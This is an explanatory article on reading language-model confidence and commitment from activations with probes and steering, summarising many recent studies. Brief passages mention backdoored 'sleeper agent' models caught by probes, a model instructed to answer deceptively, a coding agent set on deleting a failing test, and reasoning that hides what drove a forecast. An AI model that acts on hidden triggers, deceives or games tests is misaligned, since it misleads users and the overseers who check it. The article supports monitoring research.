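# Reading how firmly a language model is committed from its activations

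## Activations, probes and the different things called commitment

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. These can contain information that the text does not yet show, such as which answer is coming, how likely that answer is to be right, and whether the model will keep to it when a user objects. Researchers read this information with probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained on saved activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the earliest work of this kind to 2015, when the targets were grammar and word meaning. By 2026 the targets included truthfulness, confidence and hidden intentions. Part of the interest came from safety, because people who supervise a model want a warning before it acts.

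In several of the newer studies, researchers call what they measure "commitment". Some use the word for a model's tendency to stand by an answer, and others for the moment the answer stops changing. A measure that works well for one can work poorly for the other.

### From tokens to activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", the token for "Canberra" might get a probability of 0.80 and the one for "Sydney" 0.15. Many models generate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, in the same way before giving a final answer. A model can therefore favour an answer well before writing it.

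On each run the text passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied, has 36 of them. At every layer the model computes one list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand numbers long. That list is the activation, or hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum (leaving out some rescaling):

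activation at layer ℓ = activation at layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. Because a layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, what layer 10 adds may still be readable at layer 30. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

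A reading depends on the layer and token it is taken from. Zhang and colleagues tested all 36 layers of a model for signs of which answer it favoured, and got the best readings from around layers 20 to 22.

### Training a probe and scoring it

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will stand by an answer it has just given. The researcher puts 1,000 questions to the model, saves the activation right after each answer, and records whether the model later kept the answer or withdrew it. A logistic probe turns each activation *h* into a probability:

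p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation *h*, w·h is the sum of each weight times its matching number, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

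If an activation has only three numbers, h = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), and training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, then w·h = 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3. Adding b gives 1.8, and σ(1.8) is about 0.86, so the probe gives an 86% chance that the model will keep this answer. For a second answer with h = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the sum is −1.1 and the probability is about 0.25. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the estimate.

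A probe with thousands of weights and only 1,000 training cases can nearly memorize them, so researchers score it on held-out cases, which were not used in training. Even then, accuracy alone can mislead. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Google's Gemma 4 model answer questions and later either commit to each answer or replace it with "I don't know". The model committed in 84.7% of cases, so a probe that always predicted commitment would have been right just as often without using the activations.

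AUROC avoids this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores two answers the model kept at 0.86 and 0.60, and two it withdrew at 0.70 and 0.25. The kept answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a kept and a withdrawn answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often the predicted outcomes happen.

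A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. One comparison is a probe on a network with random weights, from which researchers can often extract a surprising amount of information. Another is a control task, in which the researcher gives the training cases random labels and checks how well the same kind of probe learns them. If it learns them nearly as well as the real labels, the original score reflects the probe's capacity more than it reflects the model. Linear probes usually do better on this check than more complex ones, which is one reason they remain the default.

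### Decodable is not the same as used

A good held-out score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes recovered tense from the networks' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy on new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started comparable networks from random vectors, accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63%.

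In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted what their probes found in BERT, an older language model. They trained a probe, erased the direction it relied on, trained another, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could identify with 85% accuracy where a phrase begins, but erasing that information left BERT's word predictions as good as before (94.0% correct before, 94.2% after). Erasing coarse part-of-speech information, such as noun or verb, cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five points. As Elazar and colleagues point out, BERT may well have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result holds only for the layer where they erased the information.

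A probe for commitment might likewise detect the difficulty or topic of a question instead of whatever produces the behaviour.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is running and watching what it writes. The direction can be the probe's own weights, or the difference between the average activations in two groups of cases. In the three-number example, subtracting 0.4 × w from the first activation lowers the probe's sum from 1.8 to −0.3 and its estimate from 86% to 43%. This drop would happen even if the model didn't use the direction, so the researcher checks whether the model now withdraws answers that it would otherwise have kept.

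Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how removing features changed both a probe's reading and the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a probe for truth in its activations. They then split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many reusable parts. Removing features to which both the probe and the model's output were sensitive flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features to which only the probe was sensitive changed the probe's reading the most but flipped 6% of the answers, and removing random features flipped 1%. On repeated samples, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, about 10.5% against 5.9%, but always in the same direction.

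A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could predict, before the answer, whether a model would be right. It also reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction, none of which consistently changed how often the model succeeded, perhaps because strengthening a sign of correctness does not supply a missing fact. Some steering also fails simply because the change does not persist through the model's layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer had no effect on behaviour, and the change faded from the activations within a few layers, but steering across a range of layers did affect the output.

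Barez and colleagues warn that adding a direction to a model's activations may disturb several features at once, so a change in behaviour shows that the addition had an influence but does not explain the mechanism. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats a readout combined with steering as a stricter test than either alone, which seems right.

Probes can also find little trace of information that a network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counts objects in images, copying activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the activation at an object's position could change the network's count, although probes found only weak traces of the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count from those positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect. This was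 a small vision model tested on simple, artificial images, but the result is a reason not to treat a weak probe as proof that the information is absent.

For some purposes, a probe need not detect the cause of a behavior. An alarm, for example, only has to go off at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The researchers built the probe from generic pairs of prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or "no", and it picked out triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Such an alarm can fail when conditions change, because a signal that only correlates with the behavior may stop doing so.

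### One question, several kinds of commitment

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it reasons for a few sentences, then answers "Canberra". How committed is it?

A model's commitment to an answer such as "Canberra" can mean several things. It can mean the chance that the answer is right, which an answer key can check. It can mean readiness to commit, which is whether the model would keep "Canberra" if it could still replace it with "I don't know". It can mean whether the answer is settled. At any point in the reasoning, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model would give "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the settling point is where the more probable answer stops changing. It can also mean whether the model keeps "Canberra" after a user replies "No, it's Sydney". A related notion, belief stability, is how well a belief holds up next to other claims that the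 model does not reject. According to *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), two beliefs with similar probabilities can differ a good deal in stability.

People also use "commitment" for choices that have no factual answer. For example, when someone asks for an opinion on a friend's weak poem, the model's reply has to favour honesty or kindness. A coding agent with a failing test may already be committed to deleting the test before it writes the command to do so.

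Two invented cases show how far these properties can diverge. In the first, a model favours "Sydney", the wrong answer, throughout its reasoning. It declines the chance to say "I don't know" and repeats "Sydney" when a user objects, so it is settled, ready to commit and resistant to challenge. In the second, a model favours "Canberra", the right answer, throughout its reasoning and gives that answer. When the user writes "Are you sure?", the model immediately apologises and switches to "Sydney". This model was settled but not resistant to challenge.

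Zhang and colleagues found a real counterpart to the first case in eight runs on an arithmetic task, where Qwen3-4B had settled on a wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before writing it.

Probes also distinguish between these quantities. Kumaran trained two probes on the same Gemma 4 activations, saved just after the model had answered and before any mention of withdrawing the answer. The probe for the later decision to commit or withdraw reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some of this gap is expected, because the model computes its later decision from its own internal state, whereas correctness can depend on facts that the model never learned and its activations therefore don't contain. The two probe directions were almost exactly at right angles. This is consistent with two distinct quantities, but two noisy directions in a space of thousands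 of dimensions would often be nearly at right angles too.

Even a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer encoded two separate measures of the model's confidence but distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

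What a probe measures therefore depends on the outcome that the researcher trains and scores it against, whatever name the result goes by.

| Quantity | Question in the example | Outcome to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of being right | How likely is "Canberra" to be correct? | An answer key |
| Readiness to commit | Would the model keep "Canberra" if it could say "I don't know"? | Its later choice to keep or withdraw |
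| Being settled | Has the favoured answer stopped changing? | The final answer in the same response |
| Holding under challenge | Does "Canberra" survive "No, it's Sydney"? | The answer after the objection |
| Priority between values | Does honesty outweigh kindness about the poem, and by how much? | The value that the reply follows |
| Being set on an action | Is the agent going to delete the test? | What the agent then does |

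## Confidence that an answer is correct

Confidence in an answer is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Such estimates can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is how well the estimates rank right answers above wrong ones, and calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the answers are right.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80%, of which 65 are right, and another 100 at 40%, of which 25 are right. Its confidence is 15 points too high in both groups. Researchers often summarize such gaps as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, so that larger bins count for more:

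ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

In this example, the ECE is ½ × |0.65 − 0.80| + ½ × |0.25 − 0.40| = 0.15. If every 80% were replaced with 65% and every 40% with 25%, the ECE would drop to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.70 because the ranking of the answers wouldn't change.

A low ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Since 90 of the 200 answers are right, a model that gave 45% every time would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The Brier score penalizes this lack of separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The Brier score is 0.23 for the original confidences, 0.21 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for a constant 45%.

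Poor calibration is easier to fix than a poor ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a batch of answers and their outcomes can fit a correction that rescales the confidence scores, but rescaling can't add information about which answers are wrong.

### Three sources of confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether models could judge their own answers. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and its probability is spread over all of them. For these questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then measured the probability it gave to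 that answer being true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly.

The following year, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements. Such classifiers separate true from false statements more accurately than methods based on output probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026).

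Researchers estimate a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, a number the model writes when asked how confident it is, or a probe on the model's activations. Users who see only text can use only the written number. A probe needs access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Whether token probability or stated confidence works better depends on the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that the average token probability of Gemma 3 27B's answers separated right from wrong slightly better than its stated confidence (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). On competition mathematics, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found token probabilities nearly useless as estimates of the chance that an answer is correct. Across three models,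 token probabilities had an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75, against 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence. One likely reason is that, after working through a solution, a model gives one next token a probability close to 1 whether or not the solution is right.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared probes with token probabilities and stated confidence on mathematics problems from outside the probes' training set. For the standard Qwen3-8B model, a probe read just before the final answer had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.75 for token probabilities, and was much better calibrated. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to state calibrated confidence. The probe still had the highest AUROC on that copy's answers (0.93 against 0.87), but the stated confidence, after recalibration, had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

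### Training a probe for accuracy

Miao and Ungar worked with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their probe predicts how often a model would get a question right if it tried many times. They trained it as follows:

1. Give the model a question and ask only for the answer, without mentioning confidence.
2. Save the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
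3. Have the model answer the same question 50 times with random sampling, and record the share of right answers, *a*. If 35 of the 50 are right, *a* is 0.70.
4. Over all training questions, find the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize Σ (a − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖². This is ridge regression. The last term penalizes large weights, and the researchers choose its strength λ on separate validation questions.
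5. Repeat for each layer and score the probes on held-out questions.

Accuracy over the 50 attempts is a finer-grained target for the probe than a single answer, which can be right by luck. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy between held-out questions.

The researchers also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were of solving a problem, without solving it. Probes trained to predict this rating explained up to 85% of its variation. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles).

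Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, and deleted one set at a time from the activations. Without the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence still explained 96 to 99% as much variation as before. Without the confidence directions, a probe for accuracy explained 72 to 96% as much. Deleting the ten directions for the quantity a probe predicted removed almost all of the variation it explained. The activations therefore hold an estimate of accuracy that is largely separate from whatever produces the stated confidence.

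The relationship also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed the directions differently, subtracting the average activation in low-scoring cases from the average in high-scoring ones. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When it had to both rate its confidence and solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. However, the combined prompt had the model give its rating before its solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from how the model prepares for the combined task.

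Researchers tested whether the stated-confidence direction affects behaviour by adding it to a model's activations or subtracting it. To derive the direction, they put each question to the model with 11 different notes, ranging from advice to assume it was probably wrong to encouragement to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence ones, which largely cancelled out the effects of the question's topic and difficulty. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B raised its average stated confidence on mathematics from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction derived from mathematics also worked on trivia, where steering could lower Llama's average from 24% to 6% or raise it to 77%. The same transfer moved Qwen2.5-7B's average by only about 5 to 7 points either way.

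Miao and Ungar then combined the two directions. For each question, they took the accuracy probe's output as a target and steered the model just enough to make it state roughly that number. On mathematics, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03, Llama's from 0.15 to 0.04 and Qwen's from 0.36 to 0.11. The answers came from a separate run without steering, so the models' stated confidence became better calibrated but their accuracy did not change. An overseer who can read activations could skip the steering and use the probe's number directly, but Miao and Ungar did not include this option in their comparison.

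### How a model arrives at the number it states

Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence before answering, whereas Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings given after the model had answered. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

The model could compute its confidence at the colon, just before it outputs the number, by attending to the question and answer. Or it could form an estimate while processing the answer, store it and retrieve it later. Activations at the line break right after the answer can distinguish these possibilities. They can't depend on later tokens, including the request for a rating, so any estimate found there formed without that request.

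In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of about 60. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word.

The researchers also overwrote the answer's tokens with average activations, so that the model could no longer assess the answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation only at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence. This shows that the information stored there can influence the rating, but because the recovery was partial, the rating may also depend on information carried by other routes.

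To rule out the possibility that the line break just holds a copy of the answer, the researchers moved activations between questions. When they put the line-break activation from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers caused no such drop.

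To trace the route, they blocked tokens from drawing on one another. With a short prompt that requested a digit from 0 to 9, they got these results:

| Connection blocked | Share of ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| From the line break to the colon | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the question and answer to the colon | about 10%, no more than in a control | none |

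So the estimate forms from the answer's tokens, collects at the line break and reaches the colon several layers later. With a longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could still reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers found that the line break plays the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with more redundancy, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

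The stored estimate is also more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Probes could also predict correctness and confidence from activations at other tokens, including some where steering had no effect. This is another case where a probe can find information that the model may not use.

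### Forecasters that reason after deciding

Forecasting is a demanding test of calibration because a forecast is useful only if its stated probability is reliable. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to forecast news events. The model receives a question, usually with several news articles, and writes its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

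The researchers trained probes at all 36 layers and at several points in the reasoning to predict whether the forecast would prove correct. Their best probe reads layer 21 late in the reasoning and uses how the activations vary together across all tokens up to that point. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. They also trained simpler probes on two GLM models that had no special training in forecasting.

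| Model | AUROC, written probability | AUROC, probe | ECE, written probability | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the forecaster, the probe's calibration error was half that of the model's written probabilities, but the probe ranked the forecasts no better. When the model wrote a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. However, the researchers fitted the probe to known outcomes and did not adjust the written probabilities. A simple correction fitted to the same outcomes might have removed much of the difference. The probe was still better calibrated on sports questions and Al Jazeera news questions, which differed from the training data, though its ECE rose to 0.140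 on the Al Jazeera set.

The GLM results are a stronger argument for probes because the ranking also improved. Some of that improvement could come from probes picking up answers or probabilities that the models had already drafted in their reasoning. After the researchers removed such cases, the gain in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out a gain of zero.

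To test how much of a forecast exists before the reasoning starts, the researchers used a larger forecaster with 32 billion parameters. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so the model had to answer immediately. On 67% of the test questions, this forced answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. The stated confidence was also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. On two sets of Al Jazeera questions, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time.

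Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and ended on the same wrong answer in 72%. A single forced pass also shows how the model's probability is spread over candidate answers. The immediate answer was right 54% of the time in the third of questions where probability was most concentrated, compared with 9% in the third where it was most spread out. The researchers used the spread and similar signals to decide when to skip the reasoning, which cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The spread is calculated from the model's output probabilities, so measuring it doesn't require a probe.

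Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to check whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning text changed no more than it would from random variation. In those 107 cases, the output of a layer-20 probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. The probe could alert an auditor to influences missing from the reasoning, but it cannot identify the article responsible unless someone removes the articles one by one.

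### Does a correctness probe work on another subject?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would answer trivia questions correctly. The predictions were also somewhat informative on mathematics, code and story-completion questions, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

Later results with probes range from near-perfect transfer to complete reversal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports one of the worst cases, in which a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, where each item combines a passage, a question and an answer. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction nearly at right angles to the original.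 The paper proposes training on several datasets at once to fix this.

How well a probe works on other datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three small models across the same three datasets. A probe on Llama beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, and by 15.2 points on the other datasets. Probes on Gemma and Qwen also beat that guess on their own datasets, but on average did worse than it on the others.

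How well a probe transfers between two tasks can depend on which one it was trained on. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for a model's evaluation of its own answer reached an AUROC of 0.93 when trained on judgements about pairs of sentences and tested on trivia, but 0.59 when the tasks were swapped.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) trains a probe to predict, for each option in a multiple-choice question, how far the model's probability is from the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The prediction is then used to adjust the probability. On four benchmarks the probe had not been trained on, this improved accuracy by an average of 14% and reduced ECE by an average of 49%. The training sets and all four benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the result shows transfer across subjects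 within one format. Anyone who wants to use a probe on a new kind of task should therefore expect to collect labelled answers from that task and test the probe on them.

### Question difficulty or the model's own state?

A probe could predict success simply by recognizing hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility, and it applies to many of the results above. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, before there is an answer to assess. In the forecaster study, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten forecasts for a question share the same prompt, so these probes cannot distinguish good forecasts from bad ones on the same question.

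According to *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes can detect the difficulty of math problems at every layer, and the readings from four models rank the problems almost identically. Surface features of the text account for about half the variation in the readings. Pushing one model's activations along the difficulty direction did not change how long it reasoned.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations for a question to predict whether a different model would answer it correctly. If a probe detects only the question's difficulty, these activations should work as well as the answering model's own. On full test sets, they did for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions.

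But models tend to fail on the same questions. The three models agreed in being right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that detects one model's success will also predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes and scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own activations now had a small advantage on all three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. In a version of the test that also drew on a 32-billion-parameter outside model, the advantage on factual questions for the three original models averaged 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC.

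This difference makes sense because whether a model has memorized a particular fact depends on its own training, while a hard mathematics problem tends to be hard for every model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) provides similar evidence using a different method. Its researchers trained two large models to predict success from questions alone, and each predicted the other's results about as well as its own.

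All these tests use activations from the question, before the model answers. A probe applied to the finished answer has more information, and researchers can then control for the question's difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and on questions about film actors. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model in a separate step whether it believed each was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it.

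Lu then took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers in one subject and tested this direction on the other, using only cases where the model's judgement was wrong. A direction for correctness should rank right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight combinations of model and subject, this direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87. Lu also separated the effect of the model's judgement from that of actual correctness. The direction for judgement transferred every time (0.57 to 0.93), while the direction for correctness did worse than guessing (0.17 to 0.44).

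Lu selected these cases because the model's judgement strongly disagreed with the facts. The two mostly agree in ordinary use, so a probe that tracks the model's judgement can still score well as a correctness probe. Such a probe will help an overseer least with wrong answers that the model would judge correct.

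## Readiness to stand by an answer

Readiness to commit, a model's disposition to keep an answer that it could still replace with "I don't know", need not match its confidence. A model that is 70% confident might keep its answer or withdraw it, because the choice also depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, committing earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when

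p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should commit whenever its confidence is above 50%. With λ = 9, it should commit only above 90%.

In this picture, a model's readiness to commit to an answer is just its confidence compared with a threshold, so a measure that ranks answers well by confidence also ranks them well by readiness, and vice versa. Real models fit this picture only loosely.

### Confidence affects whether a model answers

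*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first with four options and then with a fifth for abstaining. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of the option it chose in the first round, rescaled to match accuracy. This confidence predicted abstention in the second round far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it abstained when its confidence was below 77%, though the cutoff was gradual. It abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the others right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

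The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference in average activations between cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and cases where it barely did. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

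The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. This split is less convincing than the effect itself, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option. The model always picks its most probable option, so the measure is close to a restatement of the choice.

In the same experiments, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability in all four models (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75). Yet it improved predictions of abstention even when token probability was taken into account.

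### Answer first, decide later

Kumaran designed a two-phase experiment to find out what this extra information is:

1. The model answers a question. In a separate run, it sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, usually on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In another run, the model again sees the question and its answer. It chooses either to give the answer to a user or to abstain, which counts as "I don't know".

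The first phase does not mention the later choice. The standard second-phase prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry". A neutral version leaves the warning out. The user is fictitious, so a wrong answer has no real consequences.

Kumaran then scored each confidence signal twice on the same answers, once for how well it predicted abstention and once for how well it predicted correctness:

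decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

For Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.796 for abstention and 0.533 for correctness, so the gap was +0.26. Token probability had 0.62 and 0.66, a gap of −0.04. These are the gaps for the four models that answered without reasoning first, on SimpleQA and on the harder MMLU-Pro:

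| Model | SimpleQA, stated confidence | SimpleQA, token probability | MMLU-Pro, stated confidence | MMLU-Pro, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, using two more question sets in addition to the earlier ones. Their gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it gave almost every answer a similar rating. Across all 46 conditions, which also varied the prompt and the rating scale, the gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16. The average gap for token probability, measured in 23 conditions, was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although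 Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clear gaps on SimpleQA.

With the standard prompt, every model still abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Two explanations for the gap

The gap can be positive even when stated confidence measures only how likely an answer is to be correct. Suppose a model with perfectly calibrated confidence of this kind gives 100 answers at 80% and 100 at 40%, then keeps the answers at 80% and withdraws the rest. Its confidence separates kept from withdrawn answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 20 of the kept answers are wrong and 40 of the withdrawn ones are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.71. The gap between the two AUROCs is +0.29, which is larger than Kumaran's average.

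Kumaran therefore compares two explanations. Stated confidence could be a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, with the model abstaining when the reading is too low. Or it could be the sum of that evidence and a separate component that is unrelated to correctness but influences the decision.

The evidence itself isn't observable, so Kumaran uses token probability as a stand-in. In the non-reasoning models it was the best available predictor of correctness. The test fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and keeps what is left over:

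residual = stated confidence − (α + β × token probability)

If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 90%, the residual is +20 percentage points. If stated confidence is only evidence plus noise, the residuals should predict nothing. If stated confidence also has a separate decision component, the residuals should predict abstention but not correctness.

The results matched the second explanation. Over the eight combinations in the table, the residuals had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. The effect varied a lot between models. On SimpleQA, the AUROC for abstention was 0.77 for Gemma 4 but only 0.54 for GPT-4o. When Kumaran did the reverse and removed the part of token probability shared with stated confidence, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

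This rules out noise that affects only the rating, but not mistakes that affect both the rating and the decision. Suppose a model overrates any answer that contains a familiar name. It will state high confidence in such answers and keep them, whether or not they are right. The residuals would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model was only estimating correctness and doing it badly. Lu's finding that probes for correctness can follow the model's own mistaken judgement fits this reading. "Readiness to commit" may therefore be partly another name for the model's belief that it is right.

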